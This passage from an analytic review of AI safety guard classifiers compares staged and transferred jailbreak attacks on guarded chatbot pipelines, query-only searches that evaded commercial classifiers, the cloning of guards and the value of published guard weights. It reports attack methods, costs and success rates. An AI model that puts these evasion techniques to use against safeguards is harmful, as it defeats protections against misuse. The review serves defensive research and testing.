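| Vicuna-33B, persuasive rewording | 88% | 52–64% | 84–92% |
| Mistral 7B, plain requests, Llama Guard | 99% | 48% | 91–93% |

Each range covers both attackers who had the guard's weights and attackers who could only query it, and neither group did consistently better. The first two rows also cover two different guards.

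Mangaokar and colleagues conclude that the adapted attack always succeeded at least as often as the original attack did without a guard. Their figures in the first row don't support this, because the guards still lowered the attack's success rate by 17 to 35 percentage points. The guard's benefit almost disappeared for persuasive rewording and for Llama Guard.

Most of the guards in this study were general chat models, such as Llama 2, Vicuna and GPT-3.5, that were asked whether a text was harmful. Only Llama Guard was purpose-built. The researchers counted a reply as harmful if it contained no stock refusal phrase, which may overstate the attacks' success. The systems also had no input guard, which McKenzie and colleagues argue could easily have blocked these prompts.

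### Six classifiers at the same refusal rate

McKenzie's team, from the research non-profit FAR.AI and the UK's AI Security Institute, tested pipelines that put the same classifier before and after the protected model, Qwen3-14B. Four of the classifiers were dedicated guards: WildGuard, Llama Guard 3, Llama Guard 4 and ShieldGemma. The other two were general models, Qwen3 8B and Gemma 2 9B, prompted with instructions and a few worked examples.

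A strict guard will beat a lenient one in such a test just by flagging more. To prevent this, the researchers ran 4,000 harmless queries through each pipeline and set its thresholds so that it refused about 15% of them. Where several pairs of thresholds gave that rate, they picked the pair that made the input and output classifiers about equally strict. They acknowledge that 15% is too high for most real services, so the test favours the defender. For the prompted Gemma 2, a 15% refusal rate meant flagging prompts that scored above about 0.05 and answers above about 0.01.

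The harmful requests came from StrongREJECT, which has 313 requests on topics from fraud to violence, and ClearHarm, which some of the same researchers built and which has weapons requests with no plausible innocent purpose. The researchers used three published attacks, none adapted to the guards: persuasive rewording, rewriting a request inside another task, and random changes to the text. They made between 40 and 1,000 attempts per request with each attack, and counted the attack as successful on that request if any attempt worked. An attempt worked only if an automatic judge gave the answer the highest score for being specific and convincing.

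| Classifier on both sides | StrongREJECT, persuasion | StrongREJECT, rewriting | ClearHarm, persuasion | ClearHarm, rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65% | 76% | 99% | 100% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 57% | 0% | 84% | 28% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 47% | 1% | 77% | 42% |
| WildGuard | 41% | 4% | 64% | 100% |
| ShieldGemma | 24% | 2% | 13% | 1% |
| Prompted Qwen3 8B | 33% | 20% | 1% | 9% |
| Prompted Gemma 2 9B | 12% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

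Random changes succeeded at most 4% of the time against any guarded system, so the table leaves them out.

ShieldGemma was by far the best of the dedicated guards against persuasion. Both versions of Llama Guard did only one or two points better than ShieldGemma against rewriting on StrongREJECT. WildGuard gave no protection against rewriting on ClearHarm. Three of the four dedicated guards did worse against persuasion on ClearHarm than on StrongREJECT, although ClearHarm's requests are more blatantly dangerous.

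The prompted Gemma 2 matched or beat every other classifier in every test. ShieldGemma is the same base model with further training for moderation, and the extra training apparently didn't help on this task and may have hurt. The instructions could also explain the difference. They told the classifier to look only for dangerous information and ignore any stated context, which suits ClearHarm well. One of the worked examples is a dangerous request framed as an academic exercise, much like the persuasive rewordings in the test. The 0% is therefore a good result against a known kind of attack, but it gives little information about other kinds.

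The study reports results for pairs of classifiers, so the table doesn't show how much the second one contributed.

### Attacking one stage at a time

McKenzie and colleagues attacked the strongest pipeline by searching for a universal perturbation for each classifier in turn and combining these with persuasive rewording. Using only queries, the best combination succeeded on 71% of ClearHarm requests, while persuasive rewording alone had succeeded on none.

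The staged attack still fell 28 points short of the 99% that persuasion achieved with no guard. Most of this gap came from interference within the attack rather than protection from the classifiers, since the same attack did only slightly better on the model alone than against the full pipeline. The additions that fooled the classifiers also distracted the model, which then gave less helpful or less relevant answers. The researchers searched for each addition separately, and they expect that a version that accounted for the interference could avoid some of it.

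Results varied between runs. Four finished combinations had noticeably different attack success rates, although the parts of each had worked well separately. When the team changed the protected model or used StrongREJECT, the attack success rate still exceeded 30% in the worst case.

The 71% result depends on the attacker being able to send a very large number of requests, at a computing cost of about $1,000, and to tell which stage refused each one. A hosted service may notice the failed requests. The researchers also found vulnerabilities in Claude Opus 4 with the staged approach, but Anthropic would have banned their account for the volume of harmful queries if it had not approved the work.

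In the transfer version, the researchers developed the attack on a stand-in pipeline and then used it on the target pipeline, where it succeeded on 33% of requests. The attack needed only 40 queries per request, so monitoring is less likely to catch it. The paper's abstract presents this as evidence that attacks can work with no access to the target. However, to save time, the researchers chose their best candidates by testing them on the target's individual classifiers, which a real attacker without that access couldn't do. They argue that such an attacker could test candidates on the whole pipeline instead.

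This transfer attack relied on an output classifier that reads the complete answer. The researchers expect it to fail against a streaming classifier, which checks the text as the model writes it. But a streaming system may show the start of a harmful answer before stopping it, and an attacker could piece together fragments from several attempts.

### Making every refusal look the same

An attacker who knows which stage refused a request can solve the stages separately. Suppose a pipeline has three stages and each lets through one candidate in 100. If the attacker can see where each request failed and can combine the partial solutions, the attack takes about 300 tries, 100 per stage. If every failure looks the same, a candidate has to pass all three stages at once, which happens about once in a million tries.

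The wording and timing of a refusal can reveal which stage blocked the request. A classifier often returns a fixed message, while a model words its refusals differently each time. An input classifier can also refuse before the model has written anything. According to McKenzie and colleagues, Claude Opus 4's interface stated which component had blocked a request, and an attacker could work it out for GPT-5 from its behaviour over several requests.

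They recommend that operators make all refusals look alike, for instance by having the protected model write the refusal when a classifier flags something. To hide the timing, they suggest sending every request through all the stages even after an early one has flagged it, though the operator then pays for answers that nobody will see. Streaming is also a problem, because an answer that stops halfway shows that something flagged the output. To hide this, the operator has to hold the answer back until the check is complete.

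None of these measures would stop an attack developed elsewhere, which is why the same paper also recommends keeping classifiers private.

McKenzie's team did not test their advice on refusals and timing. Neither did Luo and Han in the broadest later study of combined defences, which measures delay only as a burden on users. Their most secure combination cut attack success by 97.4% on average, added 2.16 seconds to a response and lowered a measure of answer quality by 9.2%. On two newer small models, GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, it cut attack success by 100% and 96.3%, and it refused about 8% of harmless prompts written to look dangerous.

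These reductions apply to existing attacks. Luo and Han chose attacks that worked well on models with no defences, and they acknowledge that this may miss attacks aimed at a particular defence. They also left out the most capable proprietary models, partly because the attacks almost never succeeded on them in early trials. Their figure of 97.4% is compatible with the staged attack's 71% because theirs describes attackers who reuse published methods, while the 71% describes attackers who adapt their attack to the pipeline they face.

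Researchers have tested ways to hide timing differences in a related problem. Many services reuse stored work when a new prompt begins like an earlier one, and the faster reply can reveal what another user sent. *Isonomy* (2026) defines a defence as secure if the distributions of response times for matching and non-matching prompts differ by at most a small amount $\varepsilon$, which also limits how much an attacker can learn from one request. For a guarded chatbot, the equivalent test would compare the full distributions of response times, not just the averages, for refusals by the input guard, the model and the output guard.

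The timing of a reply can also leak information. *Mirage* (2026) reports that, on an unprotected server, a classifier could tell stored from fresh work with a score of 0.99, where 0.5 is guessing, and with a score of 0.90 using only the gaps between words. Timing differences between guard stages are probably larger, since an early refusal can skip the model, so hiding them would require longer delays.

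### An experiment on the protection that remains

To measure how many attacks still succeed against layered defenses, testers could attack five versions of one system: the model alone, the model with only an input guard, the model with only an output guard, the model with the same guard on both input and output, and the model with a different guard on each. They would set the guards' thresholds so that each guarded version wrongly refused the same small share of harmless requests, perhaps 1%, because few services could tolerate 15%.

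The testers would then run several kinds of attack on each complete version, with the same number of queries. One kind is too few, as the gap between 3% and 19% for a single guard model shows. The testers would plot attack success against the number of queries and have people check a sample of the answers. In half of the runs, the attacker would see which stage had refused. In the other half, all refusals would have the same style and timing. Comparing the halves would show how much the advice on refusals helps. Attacks developed on a stand-in pipeline would need separate runs with no access to the target's parts.

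If attacks on the guard and model together almost always failed until the attacker had sent thousands of flagged requests, a hosted service that bans accounts could rely on the combination, but an operator without monitoring would only delay the attacker. If attacks succeeded almost as often as they do against the unguarded model within a few dozen queries, account bans would come too late to help either operator.

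## Whether publishing guard weights helps attackers

Published weights probably help attackers most by letting them test attacks on their own computers, where nobody sees the failed attempts. Gradients and exact scores speed up the search for a working attack, but researchers have beaten private classifiers without either. Attacks developed on a public guard may also work on private guards that resemble it. Studies of such attacks report success rates from under 4% to over 50%.

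Publishing a guard's weights gives attackers an exact copy of the model that an operator runs if the operator hasn't changed it. Attackers may also practise on an open guard before targeting a different company's private classifiers. Evidence about the first situation is of little use in judging the second.

### What the weights add

An attacker who has the guard's weights can compute gradients, which greatly reduces guessing. If a harmful prompt has 50 tokens and the guard's vocabulary has 100,000, there are about 5 million ways to replace one token. One gradient calculation gives a rough estimate of how each replacement would change the guard's score. Without the weights, the attacker has to submit the replacements one at a time.

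Small improvements to an attack are easier to detect from a guard's scores than from its verdicts. If a change to an attack raises the share of harmful texts that pass from 50% to 52%, an attacker who sees only verdicts would have to test each version on a separate set of nearly 10,000 texts to detect the difference reliably (with a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detection). An attacker who sees scores may need only a few dozen texts, because almost every score moves a little.

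Attackers can also test a downloaded guard as many times as they like. A hosted service charges for queries and can close the accounts of people who keep triggering its classifiers. Finally, if a published guard and a private one make similar mistakes, attackers can use the published one to develop attacks on the private one.

Keeping a guard's weights private denies attackers its gradients, and also its scores if the service returns only verdicts. It is less clear how much this hinders them. In tests by Mangaokar and Hooda's team, attackers with the weights did not consistently beat attackers who could only query the guard, although most of the guards were general chat models. Many of the alterations that Bassani and Sanchez tested, such as ciphers and typos, required no access to the guard.

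### A search that sees only verdicts

*Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest evidence that attackers can do without weights. It describes a program that searches for a fixed text that, placed before a harmful request, stops a classifier from flagging it. The only feedback the program uses is whether the system flagged each attempt. In November 2025 the team, most of whom work at the UK AI Security Institute, ran it against the Constitutional Classifiers that guard Claude Sonnet 4.5 and against GPT-5's input classifier, both of which were screening for help with biological weapons and similar misuse.

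The attack on Anthropic's classifiers took 660,000 queries and cost $330, and the attack on OpenAI's took 800,000 queries and cost $210. The researchers then asked questions that the search had not used and graded the answers for specific technical detail. The average grade was 0% on both systems without the attack, and rose to 25.5% for Claude and 75.6% for GPT-5 with it, counting only non-empty answers. Further prompting raised Claude's average to 68%.

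The $330 cost excludes the months researchers spent developing the method, so it is not directly comparable to the roughly 3,700 hours that people spent on Anthropic's public challenge. The team withheld details from the paper, and experienced engineers who tried to rebuild the attack from the published version still had substantial work to do. The program attacked only the classifiers. To stop the chatbots themselves from refusing, the researchers used jailbreaks that people had already found.

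The method doesn't depend on the classifier being private, so it should work on an open guard too. It also succeeded after 25,000 to 30,000 queries against a small OpenAI model with a moderation prompt, a simple classifier that is closer to an ordinary open guard than Anthropic's system is. If a rented graphics processor can check 100 short prompts a second, 30,000 attempts on a downloaded guard take five minutes and 800,000 take a little over two hours.

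Hiding gradients and scores is a weak barrier to a determined attacker. An attacker who has the weights can search with or without gradients, so publishing the weights can't make the task harder, but it may save less work than the advantages of gradients suggest. The bigger difference is that all 660,000 queries to Claude passed through Anthropic's systems, while an attacker with the weights can search without querying the developer's systems.

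### Copying a guard from its answers

An attacker can try to build a stand-in for a private guard. In *Black-Box Guardrail Reverse-Engineering Attack*, Yao, Xia and colleagues (2025) trained an open 8-billion-parameter language model to imitate how ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Qwen3 respond to harmful prompts, using only the systems' answers and the scores they gave when asked. They report spending less than $85 on queries.

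The "rule matching rate" above 0.92 in the paper's abstract comes from multiple-choice questions about ethics. The copies did somewhat worse at detecting harmful prompts. On a set of jailbreak prompts, they caught 74% to 85% of the harmful ones, and 92% to 94% of the prompts they flagged were harmful. Their answers were also less safe than the originals'. When Llama Guard scored the answers to jailbreak prompts, where 0 is safest, ChatGPT averaged 0.025 and its copy 0.201.

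The researchers' copies may imitate the chatbots' own trained refusals rather than a guard, because the experiments did not isolate a guard in any of the three systems.

The researchers also did not search for evasions on a copy and try them on the original. They report good "transferability", meaning that a copy trained on jailbreak prompts also worked on another kind of attack prompt, but an attacker needs a copy that makes the same mistakes as the original. Suppose a guard and its copy are each right on 90% of prompts. They agree on 80% of prompts if their mistakes never overlap, and on 82% if their mistakes are independent. A copy can therefore agree with the original on most prompts and still be nearly useless for finding the original's mistakes.

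An attacker who downloads an open guard has the exact model, including all its mistakes. If copies of a private guard turn out to share the original's mistakes, keeping its weights private would protect it only until someone spent the $85 to copy it. The study shows that imitating a guard is cheap, but not that the imitation helps attackers evade the original.

### Account-level monitoring

A provider that sees queries can look for patterns across many of them. Davies and colleagues recommend this as the main defence against their attack, because its search triggers a very large number of flags before it succeeds. They ran the attack on accounts exempt from bans, and expect that ordinary accounts would probably have been banned for repeated flags.

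The protection depends on how many flags a provider tolerates and whether it can link accounts that belong to the same person. If half of the 660,000 queries drew a flag and the provider closed each account after 100 flags, the attacker would need 3,300 accounts. If the provider waited for 1,000 flags, the attacker would need 330, which some criminals could probably get.

A strict limit on flagged requests also catches honest users. In LatchBio's test, Llama Guard 4 refused 55% of legitimate biology questions. At that rate, a researcher who asked 20 such questions a day would be flagged 11 times a day and reach a limit of 100 flags in less than two weeks. A provider whose classifier makes many false alarms therefore has to look at more than the count, such as whether thousands of nearly identical requests arrive within hours. Davies and Giglemiani's team suggest combining several sources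 of data and running some checks in real time and others afterwards.

Two further measures might make an attacker's search harder. If a classifier's verdicts varied a lot at random, small improvements would be harder to detect, but honest users would be treated inconsistently. The team did not test such classifiers. Yao and colleagues suggest that providers change their guard policies over time, so that a copy goes out of date, but they did not test this either.

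None of these measures works on queries that the provider never receives. A chatbot operator using a published guard can monitor their own users, but an attacker can finish developing an attack on a downloaded copy before sending anything to the chatbot. The operator could regain some of the benefit of monitoring by changing the guard privately, because the attacker would then need to test against the changed version. The amount of testing needed depends on how well attacks transfer from the published guard to the changed one.

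### Pixels and tokens that fool one model

Image attacks barely transferred between multimodal guards in the one direct test. Shi, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf*, made hard-to-see changes to everyday photographs so that a guard would flag a harmless request containing the picture. They had the weights of four open guards: Llama Guard 3 Vision, LLaVA-Guard, Qwen-Guard and ShieldVLM. The altered images caused false alarms 75.6% to 85.9% of the time on the guard they were made for, and 0.7% to 3.7% on the other three.

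The researchers attribute the gap to differences between the guards' vision encoders, which turn an image into numbers for the language model. The results for LLaVA-Guard and Qwen-Guard fit this explanation. The two come from the same project and have similar designs, but they use different base models, and attack images did not transfer between them. However, an operator who fine-tunes an open guard will often keep its encoder, so these figures don't show that private fine-tuning protects against image attacks. Attacks that cause false alarms may also transfer differently from attacks that cause misses.

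Smaller differences between the attacker's copy and the deployed system gave little protection. Compressing, smoothing or blurring the images before Llama Guard 3 Vision processed them reduced the attack's success rate from 78.4% to between 61.4% and 71.2%.

For text, Furniturewala and Zubiaga (2025), in *Towards Inclusive Toxic Content Moderation*, changed words in online comments until a small classifier reversed its label. They did this for four classifiers, each with 110 to 125 million parameters, then tested the altered comments on Llama Guard 2, which has 8 billion. They call the transfer negligible, at 15% or less.

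The overall transfer rate understates how often attacks succeed on toxic texts, which are the ones that matter for evasion. The texts came from two datasets, Jigsaw (comments by people) and ToxiGen (machine-generated statements about minority groups). Low transfer on Jigsaw means little, because Llama Guard 2 recognised only about 6.5% of the toxic comments there even before any attack, as its policy does not cover ordinary rudeness. On ToxiGen, the transfer rate over toxic and harmless texts together was 8.3% or 14.6%, depending on which small classifier the attacker had practised on. For toxic texts alone, it was 30.8% or 42.2%. These last two figures are more useful to an attacker, because they approximate how often an attack practised on a far smaller model gets a toxic text past the guard.

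With the weights of Llama Guard 2 itself, the researchers succeeded on 80.5% of 2,000 ToxiGen texts, but this isn't a reliable bypass rate. The guard labelled only about 69% of ToxiGen texts correctly before any attack, which would be roughly 1,380 of 2,000, yet the researchers count 1,609 successes. Unless they filtered the sample, the guard must have already mislabelled some of those texts. The sample also mixes toxic texts with harmless ones, and replacing words may have made some toxic texts harmless. The comparison still suggests that having the weights helps considerably, but the published figures don't show by how much.

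### Wording that fools several models

Rewritten text seems to transfer better. *EvoHarmBench* (Jian, Cui and colleagues, 2026) started from 5,002 posts that moderation on Chinese online platforms had missed and users later reported. A language model rewrote the posts the way human rule-breakers do, over up to twelve rounds, using the moderator's verdicts and stated reasons to improve. An attempt counted as a success only if the moderator passed the text and another model judged that a reader could still recognise the harm.

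The transfer test used GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro as moderators, each with a moderation prompt. The researchers took 1,000 finished rewrites made for each moderator and tried them on the other two. The rewrites succeeded 48.7% to 55.4% of the time, which is 65.7% to 73.2% of their success rate on the moderator they were made for. All three moderators are general models, so the result may not hold for dedicated guards.

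These percentages overstate transfer because the moderators already missed many of the posts before rewriting. The table compares the three conditions for each moderator. The figures for other moderators' rewrites come from the samples of 1,000, and the rest come from the full set.

| Moderator | Misses on the original posts | Misses on rewrites made for another moderator | Misses on rewrites made for this moderator |
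|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 31.7% | 48.7–52.8% | 73.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 36.2% | 50.3–52.5% | 73.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 37.1% | 52.9–55.4% | 73.0% |

A fairer measure subtracts the misses that required no rewriting. Let $m_0$ be a moderator's miss rate on the original posts, $m_{\text{own}}$ its miss rate on rewrites made for it, and $m_{\text{other}}$ its miss rate on rewrites made for another model. The share of the attack's effect that transfers is

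$$T=\frac{m_{\text{other}}-m_0}{m_{\text{own}}-m_0}.$$

When rewrites made for Claude were tried on GPT-5.5, the share of the gain from rewriting that carried over to the new moderator was $(48.7-31.7)/(73.1-31.7)$, or 41%. Across all six pairs, the share ranged from 38% to 51%, with no further work by the attacker.

Human reviewers examined 438 rewrites that had got past a moderator. They found the harm still recognisable in 84% of those the automatic harm check had accepted. They also found harm in most of those it had rejected, so the success rates are more likely too low than too high. The benchmark contains no harmless posts, so a moderator with few misses may simply have been strict.

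Success against Gemini depended heavily on the rewriting model. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp succeeded on 73.0% of posts and Qwen3-32B on 39.9%, barely more than the 37.1% that Gemini missed without rewriting. GPT-5.5 succeeded on only 12.3%, mainly because it refused the task or produced harmless rewrites. For this kind of attack, a capable and compliant rewriting model may help an attacker more than the moderator's weights.

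### Whether wording transfers better than tokens or pixels

The four studies of transfer line up in a suggestive order.

| Study | What the attacker changed | Success on the intended target | Success after transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shi and colleagues | Pixels, to cause false alarms | 76–86% | 1–4% |
| Furniturewala and Zubiaga | Words in ToxiGen comments | 80.5% (with weights) | 8–15% of all texts, 31–42% of toxic ones |
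| McKenzie and colleagues | Added token strings, with persuasive rewording | 71% (with queries) | 33% |
| Jian and colleagues | Wording of the whole post | 72–77% | 49–55% |

A plausible reason for this order is that a pixel pattern exploits quirks of one encoder that another doesn't share. A euphemism or a pun works because the moderator has to infer the meaning, which many models may find hard in the same cases. Bassani and Sanchez's test fits this account, since its typos and veiled expressions were not aimed at any particular guard and still raised the average miss rate.

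The studies differ in too many other ways to settle the question, including their models, languages and definitions of success. Only Shi's team and Jian's team attacked every model in a group and compared the results. The moderators in Jian's test also did the same job under the same kind of prompt, which may have led them to make similar mistakes. The results of McKenzie's team are a partial counterexample, because token strings from classifiers built on Qwen3 still worked on a pipeline built on Gemma 2. Persuasive rewording alone had never beaten that pipeline on the same requests, so the strings must have contributed.

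Testers could separate the effects by attacking the same group of guards with the same harmful texts, once with rewording and once with added tokens. They would try each attack on all the other guards and subtract the texts that those guards missed without it. If rewording does transfer better, publishing weights makes little difference to the attacks that need the least skill, since people can develop them on any moderator they can reach. Publication would matter mostly for token strings found by search and for image patterns, and mostly to operators who run the same guard that the attacker downloaded.

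### What the attacks cost

Money was not the obstacle in any of the attacks for which researchers published a cost.

| Attack | Feedback the attacker used | Cost | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davies and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.5's classifiers | Flagged or not | $330 | Average grade up from 0% to 25.5%, or 68% with further prompting |
| Davies and colleagues, GPT-5's input classifier | Flagged or not | $210 | Average grade up from 0% to 75.6% |
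| Yao and colleagues, three chatbots | Answers and requested scores | Under $85 | Imitations, with no evasion tested |
| McKenzie and colleagues, by queries | Which stage refused | 507 GPU-hours | 71% of requests |
| McKenzie and colleagues, by transfer | Scores from a stand-in | 15 GPU-hours | 33% of requests |

The last two rows come closest to showing how much access to a model's weights helps an attacker, because McKenzie's team had the weights of the stand-in model. The transfer version used about 3% of the query version's computing time and achieved nearly half its success rate. The team estimated that the query version cost about $1,000, so at the same rate for computing time, the transfer version cost around $30.

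The query attack used far more compute, however. It ran 80 separate searches averaging about 6.3 GPU-hours each, while the transfer attack ran 10 averaging 1.5. Part of the difference in time per search came from how the researchers reached the output guard, rather than from gradients or scores. In the query version, they could reach it only through the protected model's answers, so they had to run that model to test each candidate for the guard. With the stand-in, they could test each classifier directly. The transfer attack might have done better with the query attack's 507 GPU-hours, and the query attack might have reached 33% long before using all of them.

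The two versions also gave the attacker different information about the target. Neither used the target's own weights, which are the advantage an attacker would have against an operator with a published guard.

### What open weights give defenders

Outside testing is the best-supported benefit of publishing guard weights. Nearly everything known about how guards fail on typos, added refusals or ciphers comes from researchers who downloaded the guards and ran them without asking permission. Outsiders can't measure how a private guard responds to gradient-based attacks, because doing so requires its weights.

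People can test a private classifier only if the company admits them or doesn't notice them. Davies and Giglemiani's team could finish their search because they had accounts that the two companies would not close. They told both companies about the attack at least six weeks before publication, and both reproduced it and began working on countermeasures. Researchers without the backing of a government institute would probably have lost their accounts partway through, so in this case secrecy kept out less well-connected testers as well as attackers.

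Third parties can use published weights to repair a guard, though the examples are small. Furniturewala and Zubiaga switched off one attention head at a time in Llama Guard 2 to find which ones their attack exploited. On 1,000 texts that had fooled the guard, switching off a single head raised its accuracy from 3.3% to 40.6%. Both finding and applying this change required the weights. Feng and Zang's team repaired WildGuard in a similar way.

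There is little evidence that such repairs withstand new attacks. Furniturewala and Zubiaga tested the altered guard on attacks made for the original, but an attacker can download the repaired version and search for new ones. They report in their abstract that the repair reduces accuracy on ordinary inputs by at most 0.6 percentage points, but they acknowledge in their limitations that they had not yet measured this reduction for Llama Guard 2. A third party who publishes a repair also cannot make operators install it.

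McKenzie and Hollinsworth's team expect fine-tuning on private data to reduce transfer, but they did not test this. The nearest evidence comes from Jian and colleagues, who fine-tuned three open general models on 5,000 labelled posts from a real moderation platform. After fine-tuning, the success rate of rewriting attacks fell from 92.2% to 89.1% for one model and rose slightly for the other two (from 91.2% to 91.4% and from 90.6% to 92.5%).

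The result shows that private training data did not make these models harder to attack through queries. It doesn't show whether an attack developed on the public version would still work on the fine-tuned one. If attacks carried over almost unchanged, private fine-tuning would improve accuracy on the operator's own traffic but would not hide the model's weaknesses from attackers. If they rarely carried over, attackers would have to query the operator's service, and monitoring those queries would become useful again.

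Publishing guard weights also helps attackers in a way that the debate over evasion tends to leave out. Shi's team needed the guards' weights to make their misleading images, and someone who posted such images online could get other people's legitimate requests blocked. The attacker could also choose which violation the guard reports. On Llama Guard 3 Vision, the researchers made the guard label harmless pictures as violent crime 80.6% of the time. Operators who count flags against accounts would punish users for pictures they had innocently downloaded. Because the images transfer poorly between guards, the attack is limited to services that run the guard the attacker downloaded, and an operator who keeps the choice of guard secret would be harder to target.

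The harms and benefits of publishing guard weights fall on different people. A large company with its own monitoring staff and a contract with outside testers gains little from publishing its classifier and lets attackers practise on it. A small operator who can't afford to build a guard gets one that others have examined, and might otherwise have none. Attackers have the weights too, so the guard will mainly stop people who don't prepare attacks against it.

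### One guard, with and without its weights

None of these six studies compared attacks of equal effort on the same guard with and without access to its weights. Testers could run this comparison on any open guard by giving the weights to some attackers and withholding them from others.

One team of testers would put the guard behind a service in front of a capable chat model and set its threshold so that it flagged perhaps 1% of harmless requests. Several other teams of similar skill would attack it, each with the same number of working hours and the same computing budget. They would differ only in their access:

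- the guard's weights, with unlimited private attempts;
- scores from the service, with no limit on queries;
- verdicts from the service, with no limit on queries;
- verdicts from the service, with accounts closed after a fixed number of flags;
- the weights of the public guard, when the service runs a version fine-tuned on private data.

Each team would hand over its finished attack, and the testers would try it on 300 harmful requests the attackers had never seen. With 300 requests, the margin of error on a success rate near 50% is about 6 percentage points, so the experiment could detect large differences but not small ones. Skill varies between teams, so each kind of access would need more than one team. The testers would also record how the success rate rose over time, because one team might take two hours to reach a level that takes another team two weeks.

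If the teams with weights did only slightly better than those with unlimited verdicts, access to gradients and scores would matter little, and the argument for keeping weights private would depend on monitoring. The fourth group's results would show whether closing accounts stops the search for attacks or only makes it harder. If that group failed while the others succeeded, a company that monitors its users would have a good reason to keep its classifier private, but an operator without monitoring would lose little by using a public one.

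The last group would matter most to operators who already rely on open guards. If attacks on the public version failed on the fine-tuned one, a modest amount of private training data would restore much of the protection those operators lost when the weights were published. If the attacks still worked, operators would have to assume that anyone willing to spend an afternoon practising can get past the guard, and focus on the model behind it.

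## Whether published robustness scores can be trusted

Developers publish test scores for almost every open guard, and operators choose between guards partly on those scores. Most of the scores come from static test sets, where a high score is weak evidence that a guard resists attack, because guards often do worse on new prompts and much worse against attackers who adapt. However, some of the reported drops come from differences between the test sets rather than from the guards.

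### How a guard can score well without being robust

Guard developers draw their training and test data from the same few public collections. *Safety Through Reasoning* (2025), a study of guards that reason before giving a verdict, uses two of them, WildGuardMix and Aegis 2.0, for both training and testing. Each collection keeps its training and test examples apart, but both parts share sources, topics and style. One team's test items can also end up in another team's training data. A safety classifier in *TAP* (2026) was trained on 90 harmful requests from JailbreakBench and 509 from AdvBench, and other researchers test guards on both benchmarks.

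In the best audit by a guard developer, Oblakov and colleagues compared HiveTraceGuard-Pro's training data with the public tests they used. At least 21.3% of the Aegis 2.0 test prompts overlapped with the training data, as did at least 27.1% of a Russian set of prompt injections (instructions meant to override the ones the AI system already has). The guard caught all but 4 of the 4,417 Russian injections and 88% of the same items in English. The audit found little overlap for the English versions, though it could not detect training examples that were translations of test items. The developers also emphasised Russian when building the guard, so overlap may explain only part of the difference.

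Overlap between training and test data doesn't always raise a score by much. Oblakov's team flagged NVIDIA's Nemotron guard because its training data came partly from Aegis 2.0 and overlapped the test examples. Nemotron had the highest F1 score on the Aegis prompts, 0.87, but four other guards reached 0.86. Some test sets also have little overlap. *StepGuard* (2026), which describes a guard for AI agents, reports that at least 99.7% of its test instructions had no close match in the training data.

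Datasets that draw on the same source can overlap unintentionally. *ExpGuard* (2026) found that 18.6% of its own dataset had close matches in BeaverTails, because both had taken prompts from an older collection of conversations. The figure for WildGuardMix was 5.1%.

A classifier can also score well on texts it has never seen if they come from the same datasets as its training texts. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) trained simple classifiers on the internal activity of language models, using 18 datasets of malicious and harmless text. Six of the datasets contained only malicious text and five only harmless text, so a classifier that recognised a dataset's style could often guess the label. The probability that a random malicious text scored higher than a random harmless one was 0.996 when the training and test texts came from the same datasets. It fell to 0.912 when Fomin held out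 each dataset in turn and tested on it. On one dataset, accuracy fell from 94.5% to 69.1%.

Static attacks may also be a poor match for the guard under test, since they usually worked against an earlier system. Alotaibi and Ahmed note that researchers first tested several of the safeguards in their study against an older search for odd-looking token strings, an easier test than their own search for fluent prompts. The same problem affects tests of chat models. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) reports a success rate of at most 0.2% in campaigns of 50,000 attempts with fixed disguises, and far more weaknesses found with adaptive attacks.

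Repeated easy items can inflate a classifier's average score. *Intent Laundering* (2026) found that over 45% of AdvBench's 520 requests are near-identical to others in the set. A guard that caught all of those and half of the rest would score about 73%.

### Ten guards on old and new prompts

Young tried to measure how much public test sets overstate the accuracy of guard models. He ran ten open guards on 1,445 prompts in 21 categories, 1,300 from public collections and 145 that he wrote. Most of the new prompts were harmful requests with a business, research or personal pretext. Qwen3Guard 8B had the best overall accuracy, 85.3%, but it fell from 91.0% on the public prompts to 33.8% on the new ones. Granite Guardian 3.2 5B had the smallest drop, from 56.2% to 49.7%.

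These figures combine accuracy on harmful and harmless prompts. About 38% of the public prompts were harmless, compared with 7% of the new ones, and most guards handle harmless prompts well. A guard that flagged everything would score 62% on the public set and 93% on the new one, so it would seem to generalise better than any guard in the study. The last two columns below remove this effect by giving the share of harmful prompts each guard caught, calculated from Young's published accuracies. The ranges reflect uncertainty about how each guard labelled the ten harmless new prompts.

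| Guard | Accuracy, public | Accuracy, new | Harmful caught, public | Harmful caught, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 90–91% | 29–36% |
| WildGuard 7B | 87.1% | 41.5% | 83–84% | 37–45% |
| Granite Guardian 3.3 8B | 84.8% | 46.9% | 82–83% | 43–50% |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 66.2% | 27.6% | 47–49% | 22–30% |
| Nemotron Safety Guard 8B | 64.8% | 24.1% | 48–49% | 18–26% |
| Granite Guardian 3.2 5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | 49–51% | 46–53% |
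| Llama Guard 3 8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 21–22% | 19–27% |

(The paper's list of sources adds up to 1,545 prompts. The calculation assumes 935 harmful and 510 harmless prompts, which fits the stated total and the published accuracies.)

Llama Guard 3 8B's apparent drop of 26 points disappears, because it caught about a fifth of the harmful prompts in both sets. Granite Guardian 3.2's drop also disappears. Young suggests that Granite Guardian may be a better choice where operators expect new attacks, but it caught only half of the harmful prompts and misclassified about a third of the harmless ones. Qwen3Guard's drop of 53 points or more is real, since Young's margin of error for the new set is 8.2 points, far too small to account for it.

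### Contamination or a different kind of prompt

Young's data can't show whether Qwen3Guard had memorised the public prompts. He acknowledges this and lists unfamiliar prompt styles and real differences in ability as other possible explanations. He did not compare the prompts with any guard's training data.

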